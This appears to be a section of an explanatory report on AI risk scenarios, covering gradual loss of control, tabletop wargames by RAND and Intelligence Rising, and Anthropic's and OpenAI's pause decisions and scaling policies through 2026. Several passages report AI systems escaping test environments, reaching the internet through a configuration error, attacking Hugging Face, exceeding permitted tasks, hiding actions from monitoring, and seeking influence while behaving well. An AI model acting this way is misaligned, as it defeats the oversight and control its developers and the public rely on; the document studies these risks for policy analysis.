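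One reader objected to the idea that things go well unless there is a catastrophe. The developers of social media and processed food, for example, did little to prevent the long-term harm their products caused. On this view, a good future with AI would require people to become much better at solving shared problems, which is unlikely to happen by luck. Karnofsky's claim is narrower, however. He discusses only how to avoid a takeover, and people could avoid one and still suffer badly from AI.

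### Losing control slowly

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper." People use machine learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones they care about. For example, a police force that wants less crime might train a system to reduce reported crime, and the system might do this by discouraging victims from reporting it. People notice such problems and correct the measures, but over time the systems get better at satisfying the measures than people are at correcting them.

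In the second part, training may produce systems that seek influence, which Christiano compares to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such systems tend to gain influence unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. They behave well while that serves them, until a war or another shock causes many of them to fail at once and people cannot regain control. Christiano wanted a story that could happen under business as usual, so that people who doubt sudden leaps in AI would not dismiss the whole danger.

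Misleading measures are an old problem, though, and institutions have found ways to deal with them. Governments check police crime figures by asking random households whether they have been victims. AI could make the figures easier to manipulate, but it could also make such checks cheaper. Christiano's first ending requires manipulation to improve faster than checking for a long time, in most of the places that matter.

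*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if AI systems do not seek it. Governments have looked after their people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers. If AI does most of this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose ways to put pressure on them, such as going on strike.

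Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide small loans because fewer borrowers then default. Its rivals do the same. For large loans, the AI makes recommendations and managers check them. The managers accept 99 of every 100, so the bank stops paying them to check. Ten years later, nobody at the bank knows how to judge a loan. Each decision made sense, and a bank that refused would have lost business. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same process happening in the economy, culture and government at once. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect people.

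Critics can reply that people would still have votes and property, and could ask their own AI systems for advice. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet politicians seek their votes. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, so they are an imperfect guide to a country where hardly anyone works. And even if good advice showed every bank manager the problem, competition might still prevent any one of them from stopping alone.

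This matters for AI 2040's Plan A, in which most people come to live on the Citizen's Dividend. The dividend would protect them only if voters kept control of the government after it no longer depended on their work.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change but think institutions can cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it, as they have of earlier technologies, even if it eventually changes most of the economy.

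Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products built on them and the use of those products. A better model can be released overnight, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too. They think many people will move into jobs supervising AI.

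They also regard races to cut corners as a familiar problem. Companies in many industries could save money by being less safe, but regulators, courts and customers often penalize them for it. They prefer policies that help society withstand and recover from failures, such as better cyber defences, rather than policies that restrict AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

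Slow adoption would not prevent every danger, because a developer can use a new model in its own research long before any hospital buys it. OpenBrain, the fictional developer in AI 2027, does this and needs few customers to begin an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research would speed up so much, because researchers still have to run experiments and learn from the real world.

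In late 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, published a joint statement with several members of the AI 2027 team. Both sides agreed that AI as capable as the systems in AI 2027 would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that alignment was unsolved, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree about how likely such rapid progress is. But because both sides object to a secret intelligence explosion, a government could support outside checks on research inside AI companies without first deciding who is right.

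### Learning from accidents

The catastrophic scenarios assume that companies fear their rivals more than they fear courts or customers, that regulators act late, and that voters demand a halt only when it is too late. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that regulators can keep up. These assumptions are too simple. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most American adults already wanted proof of safety before anyone built superintelligence. Unlike the company in Karnofsky's story, some companies paused work after the incidents of 2026.

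Other industries have sometimes stopped selling or using profitable products after accidents, even when a rival stood to gain. Airlines kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in October 2018, but regulators around the world grounded the model within days of a second crash in March 2019. The American ban lasted 20 months, although Airbus was competing for the same customers.

Regulators need time for this, however. If they take two years to write a rule after an accident, and developers replace their models every six months, the rule will take effect four models later. It may still be useful if the newer models fail in similar ways. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most hospitals and banks would not yet have bought the product by then.

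Developers also have to find out why an AI system misbehaved. Air crash investigators can use flight recorders to work out why a plane went down, but in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, researchers spend about a week examining an AI system that stole money and still can't explain why it did so. The company then trains its systems not to steal, without knowing whether they have become honest or only more careful not to get caught.

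## Games in which people play companies and governments

The colleague in Karnofsky's story refuses every request because Karnofsky wrote him that way. In a game, the designers choose the opening situation and the rules, but the players decide how each character acts. One player might run an AI company while another plays the American president, and each pursues the interests of that role without knowing what the others will do. A plan may fail because another player has a good reason to block it, and a single author can easily overlook that reason.

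Games also let officials practise for crises. In the RAND report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the American government to manage mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

Robot Insurgency is typical of RAND's games. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, so it resembles one of Karnofsky's nearcasts.

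An expert first briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died, and nobody knows who is responsible for the attack. The players ask questions, discuss their goals, and recommend a response to the president.

After a week of game time, the expert returns and reports that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players make new recommendations, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier ones. In some sessions they also work backwards to identify what the government could have done before the attack. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different sessions.

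In the four sessions that RAND ran from spring 2025, the best response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. They also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could identify them or switch them off.

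Nobody in these sessions plays China, an AI company or the rogue agents. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the crisis gets worse in the same way whatever the players recommend in the first. The game can therefore show what American officials would want to know in a crisis, but not how a rival would respond to them.

### Intelligence Rising

Opposing teams play Intelligence Rising. Its designers date it to 2018, although one of them, Shahar Avin of Cambridge University, had tried an early version with two Oxford researchers in July 2017. It had no fixed rules until 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher, another designer, said that attempts to make it shorter had not worked.

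There are usually four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams make their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of their choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice rolls and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

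Research moves the teams up a technology tree with four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy it in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system makes the game end badly. For example, if each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 49 per cent with two systems and 34 per cent with three.

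*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. The others were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and, in four cases, AI companies. Most of the games for existing groups had 8 to 12 players.

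After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form that described the game and rated how strongly eleven themes had featured, but the facilitators did this for only 17 of the 43 games. In 2024 a fourth researcher, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator listed the patterns they had noticed, and together they sorted the lists into twelve groups. The study therefore reports what three people remember, and it seldom gives numbers to support words such as "often" and "usually".

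They recall that racing was common, and that the companies almost always raced one another when research was public. The companies told governments that safety was important, but put off their own safety research or tried to get someone else to pay for it. More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from getting there first, usually with a government and a company from the same country acting together.

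No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier, before they had the most powerful system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, though they consider them perhaps less realistic.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team cheated. The best endings followed early efforts to build trust and a treaty with thorough verification, much as in AI 2040's Plan A, but even then, whether the AI was safe usually depended on dice rolls.

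Government teams were mostly slow. Some were still dealing with misinformation and data protection while the companies were automating large numbers of jobs. A score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories. The invasions set Western companies back but did not stop them.

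### Players or rules?

The games' rules strongly influenced some of these patterns. The following table separates what the designers and facilitators contributed to each pattern from what the players chose.

| Pattern | From the design | From the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act too late | New AI products cause problems unless governments act in advance | They spend their few actions on problems that have already appeared |
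| China takes over its AI companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks | Chinese government and company teams plan together without being told to |
| American policy changes abruptly | There is an election every two turns, partly decided by dice | They decide how the new president behaves |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator privately gives each party a chance to cheat | They choose to cheat |
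| Nobody delays deployment | There are conditions for winning, and the game is about to end | They turn down an explicit offer to delay |

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to make players consider the possibility. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate.

The results in the last two rows depend most on the players, but the end of the game affects them too. A real company that holds back a model this year can release it next year, whereas a team that holds back on the final turn gains nothing by waiting. Nobody can punish a team that breaks a treaty on the final turn. Cooperation often breaks down when players know a game is about to end, so these results may exaggerate how readily companies would deploy and governments would cheat.

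Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also regularly discussed their experiences with each other, so their recollections are not independent. Start-ups appear in the game only as outside shocks, although they were producing many of the leading AI products by 2024.

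The players were not representative of decision-makers. At least 39 of the 43 groups included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing China. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

The games mostly show how Western players imagine the Chinese government. This undermines one of the study's more surprising findings, that teams playing China were generally more consistent about safety than teams playing the United States. The facilitators say they have become more willing to accept China "winning" the AI race, especially under an agreement that protects the independence of Western countries, but the games are a poor reason to change one's mind about the Chinese government.

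### RAND's Day After games

RAND calls its method "Day After" because players face a crisis that has already begun. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games on nine scenarios run in a single year on RAND's Infinite Potential platform. RAND has since reported running hundreds of simulations.

RAND covers many of these games in combined reports. One report covers 26 games, held from June 2025 to February 2026, about a period when governments could lose legitimacy, economies could become unstable and people could lose control of AI. Two of its five scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Another report covers 17 games, held from October 2025 to February 2026, that took place in Europe or used European scenarios.

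A third report, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. It also uses Business and Civil Society, so adding the three reports' totals could count some games more than once.

The economic games typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could replace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment benefits could handle. They also warned that a government that relies on income tax would collect less just as more people needed help. They worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist regulation. Slowing AI down might ease these problems but could let China get ahead, and players found no good way to avoid this trade-off.

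The RAND researchers recommend live monitoring of the labour market and emergency spending that legislators approve in advance and that starts once job losses pass a set level. They also want the government to be able to run its own tests of frontier AI instead of relying on what the companies report.

Players in other games had the same difficulty in checking a company's claims. RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. In the game, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to judge both claims. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American developers, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage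 to reach an understanding with China.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, and later attacks AI infrastructure. Players were again unsure who was responsible, and struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with the federal government.

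Other requests were more specific to the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants most wanted better disease surveillance, but disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. In the second turn of an exercise in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, a highly capable open-weight model spreads. Participants had to consider how to limit misuse of the model, which is hard to monitor, and whether to share intelligence about the threat with potential adversaries as well as trusted allies.

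Unsurprisingly, people facing a pandemic ask for disease surveillance. RAND's notetakers also look for capabilities and plans that players want, so every game produces a list of them. The players do not have to give up anything for what is on the list. If they could choose only two items, as teams in Intelligence Rising can take only two policy actions a turn, readers could learn more from the reports about which items matter most.

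The mix of players also matters. In the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. All the players in one session were officials, while another session had only one official. The analysts may understand AI better than most officials do, but a president would not turn to them for advice.

### Starting from April 2027

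The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise also has opposing roles. In each session, players take over the story of AI 2027 in April 2027, act as its governments and companies, and decide what happens next. More than 200people have taken part, including experts and policymakers, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals.

The published results are mostly episodes, such as the game in which a lie detector led to a coup, rather than counts of how often players paused or lost control of their AI. Episodes are enough for a writer who needs ideas, since one session can reveal a possibility the writer had missed. But an episode that happened once is weak evidence of how likely it is.

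The starting point also limits what the exercise can show, because the players did not choose the race between OpenBrain and its rivals, which is well under way by April 2027. The team used earlier games to write the later parts of AI 2027, so similar decisions by new players are not fully independent support for the story.

### How much the results can show

If 40 independent teams had been offered a delay and all had refused, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 7 per cent of such teams would accept. But the games of Intelligence Rising had the same rules, the same three facilitators and many players from the same social circles. If they therefore provided only as much evidence as three independent games, that upper limit would rise to 63 per cent. More games with the same facilitators would not help much. A few games run by people who had never met them would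 be more useful, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop their own games.

The players' concern about AI could make the result more convincing. If people who worry about AI safety still deploy a risky system, executives who worry less might be even more likely to. But a player acting as a technology company may do what they think such a company would do, even if they disapprove. The result would then reflect the players' low opinion of technology companies.

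Players also don't face the real consequences of their decisions. A real chief executive who delays a product could lose the company's lead and their own job, while one who releases a dangerous system could cause deaths, including their own. Because the first risk encourages speed and the second caution, it is hard to say whether real executives would be more careful than the players.

The clearest recurring finding is that governments know too little about what AI companies have built. It comes up in Intelligence Rising and in several of RAND's games, including ones about jobs and about foreign interference. Rivalry with China also repeatedly discourages players from slowing down, but this is weaker evidence because the designers usually build the rivalry into the game. It would be stronger evidence if players started a race in a game that opened without one. RAND's *Insights from the Development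 and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between countries as they develop and adopt AGI. This game is closer to Intelligence Rising than the Day After games are and could help test its results.

Cooperation with China looks much easier in some games than in others. Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots were willing to seek an understanding with China, and players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted its help against a rogue AI. In Intelligence Rising, agreements were rare and teams often broke them. One likely reason is that nobody plays China in the RAND games, so players can recommend cooperation without anyone refusing it or demanding something in return.

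Only Intelligence Rising shows players refusing to delay deployment, because players in the Day After games described here act as advisers rather than as a company with a finished model. The real companies that paused work in 2026 could expect to resume it later.

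## What Anthropic and OpenAI planned and what they decided, 2023 to 2026

In the game Intelligence Rising, no team held back its most powerful system because of an immediate danger. Real companies have a more mixed record. In 2023, Anthropic published a plan for several possible futures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their most valuable work after their own models misbehaved.

### Anthropic's three worlds

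Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard this problem would be and divided the possibilities into three scenarios, named for how manageable the technology turns out to be rather than how well people make decisions.

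| Scenario | How hard AI is to make safe | Anthropic's research | Anthropic's public role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The methods of 2023 are largely enough | Speed up useful AI and reduce everyday harms | Help policymakers with lost jobs and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers and find safe ways to train powerful models | Spread those methods to other developers |
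| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail | Sound the alarm so that institutions prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic also describes a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress while safety researchers catch up.

Anthropic then looked for research worth doing in all three worlds. It wanted better methods for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a system is. The methods might prevent a catastrophe in the intermediate world. They would fail in the pessimistic world, where the measurements would help the company convince everyone else that the methods had failed.

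This is a sensible way to choose research, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know which world they were in. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it intended to treat the worst case as possible until it had sufficient evidence against it. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but Anthropic didn't say what evidence would be sufficient.

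Anthropic's three scenarios also leave out rivals. Anthropic mentioned competitive races as a danger, but the scenarios differ only in how hard it is to make AI safe. They don't show what the company would do if it warned of danger and a competitor ignored the warning.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. No accident prompted this decision, and Anthropic may have given up a chance to release a popular chatbot before ChatGPT appeared that November. It began releasing Claude roughly a year later, after other companies had narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available models, which made holding it back less important.

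Anthropic stayed close to the leaders because it expected the most serious problems to appear only in systems of nearly human ability. Researchers who refused to build such systems would therefore be unable to study those problems. The argument has some force, but it always gives a careful company a reason to keep up with careless ones.

### A promise to pause

In the same document, Anthropic said it would soon promise to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. It published the promise in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

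A conditional promise like this is easier to make than a promise to slow down now, because no one has to stop work until the danger appears. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is twenty years away can agree to it as readily as someone who expects one next year. GovAI credits such policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

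Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the most capable models. In Holden Karnofsky's 2023 story, much the same argument helps bring about a catastrophe, though a fictional outcome does not show that the argument is wrong.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset some people because they had understood the policy as a way for Anthropic to bind itself in advance. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

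Critics can reply that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to revise the promise. The warning in the earlier versions makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also means governments and employees had less protection than many of them thought.

The new condition is also weak because only one company at a time can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause during a close race, when cutting corners is most tempting. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause would avoid this, but each company would then need a way to check that the others had paused.

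Anthropic lists four more versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the policy's first two years. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it makes the policy a poor guide to what the company will do a year later.

### Pauses in August

Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some of their work within six months of the newsletter Transformer's report on version 3.0, which was titled "The end of voluntary pauses". The table lists the companies' main decisions from August to November. Each company acted alone, although OpenAI soon promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators.

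| Decision | Trigger | Cost accepted | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company | Lost training time and a delay to its largest run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training and outside cyber tests, August | Its models had also acted outside their instructions in tests | Lost training and testing | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
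| Anthropic invites evaluators to work inside the company, September | Faster progress, and the attack by OpenAI's models | Staff time and some secrecy | Ongoing | Still in force in November |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and some internal use | 11 days | Repairs, after OpenAI tested its own defences |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | Income from an October release | Open-ended when announced | Nothing by early October |
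| Anthropic postpones its next large training run, November | No incident; Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first | A later model, and engineers moved to other work | At least six weeks | Planned to end in January |
| Anthropic delays using new models for AI research, November | Concern about AI improving itself | Slower research after each new model | 14 days for each model | Continuing as an experiment |

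OpenAI's August pause in training came after a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, cites worries about alignment as well as security. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, describes the paused work as reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

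Anthropic described its own pause in a post at the end of August. It stopped using its riskier training tasks for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations that involved outside systems. The two companies had no agreement to pause, but because they did so at around the same time, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

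Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which is the least demanding.

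Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers could use extra time to study this behaviour directly. He thinks even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He agrees with AI 2040's Plan A that extra time is valuable, though he wants much less of it.

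He also wants to gain this time without anyone losing by it, so his plan for a coordinated slowdown would preserve the developers' commercial advantage and the American lead. He therefore combined the slowdown with restrictions on chip exports to China and protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This combination makes American companies more likely to agree to the slowdown and China less likely to.

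Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed, and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He said pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* he added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, but that would not address the danger Amodei put first, since a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

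The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. He also reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Some readers suspected Anthropic of advertising itself before going public.

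### A second pause and two agreements

On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and much of their internal use. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October.

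OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed work, so a rival that had paused in sympathy would not have known for three weeks.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

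According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model failed internal safety tests. It gave up a product it had already paid for, whereas a pause in training would have meant giving up future products. But OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back, since a model that exceeds its instructions would annoy customers and expose the company to lawsuits.

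Governments did less. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. This could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency, where players needed to know whether China was behind an attack. But the two countries did not agree to limit anything, and they used different names for the talks.

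On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors. No law enforces the accord, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. It gave the companies a common standard to cite and placed almost no burden on them. It was also acceptable to Trump, who had just rejected a slowdown.

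### What the companies offered in November

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei published a sequel to his essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay would last from November until at least January and that no safety incident had caused it.

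Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It continued smaller research projects, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay. He said the company would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January.

Amodei also announced the 14-day rule, under which Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. He suggested 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every company, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

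The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer lame. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, at least close to the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

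The actual delay would be shorter than either total, because research continues with the previous model during each wait. If a new model would make research twice as fast, a company that waits 14 days loses seven days of progress, or six weeks over six generations. With the longer waits, it would lose six to nine months. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule is a nine-month wait, more than three times as long as Amodei's longest proposal.

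In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could do so safely. He wants a law that covers risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the pace of progress. The law would let regulators block a dangerous model.

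Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied a few hours later with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. They said OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company that decides on its own to slow down can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Diario TI notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

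Amodei's proposal resolves more of these questions because it relies on law, but a government must be willing to pass that law. The American president in November 2026 had rejected a slowdown two months earlier.

The embedded evaluators, the first and least demanding step, were supposed to make voluntary promises easier to check. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the original commitment but thought neither company was providing the employee-like access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

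### Early, late or small

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining comes closest to a good decision made early. The company acted alone, before its next model existed, and accepted a delay of at least six weeks. AI 2040's Plan C requires only a month, though its delay comes later, when AI is about to take over AI research. Anthropic's decision was early only relative to its next model, because it followed a summer of incidents, including some at Anthropic.

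The pauses of August and September fit the assumption that companies act after a warning even when doing so sets them back. They count against Cotra's and Karnofsky's stories, in which managers never stop work. But the pauses were short. Pausing for 11 days would use up about an eighth of a company's three-month lead.

The 14-day rule, the White House accord and the new condition in Anthropic's scaling policy are small steps taken under competition. In each, the companies made only concessions they could sustain even if their rivals made none. The overall record fits the pragmatic scenarios better than the optimistic ones.

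Some of this restraint may also have been in the companies' interest. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a reputation for caution helps a company hire, and a scenario writer can explain a six-week delay without assuming unusual virtue. But thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

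Nearly everything known about the companies' motives comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI did not have to show what it lost by pausing in September, and outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's statement that no incident caused its November delay. Companies also announce their pauses but seldom announce that they considered a pause and decided against it, so the seven known decisions to hold back could be a small fraction of the times they considered doing so.

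The September pause also ended after OpenAI had repaired faults it could identify, such as software flaws and configuration mistakes. Those repairs make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't stop it from trying. The committee in AI 2027 has no such fault to repair in Agent-4 and can't tell how long a solution would take. No company is known to have waited a year in that situation while a rival released better models.

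Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but according to thezvi, he doesn't explain why he believes it can or how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic left much the same question open in 2023, when it promised to keep the pessimistic scenario in mind until it had sufficient evidence against it.

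## How a strategy is drawn from scenarios, and whether it helps

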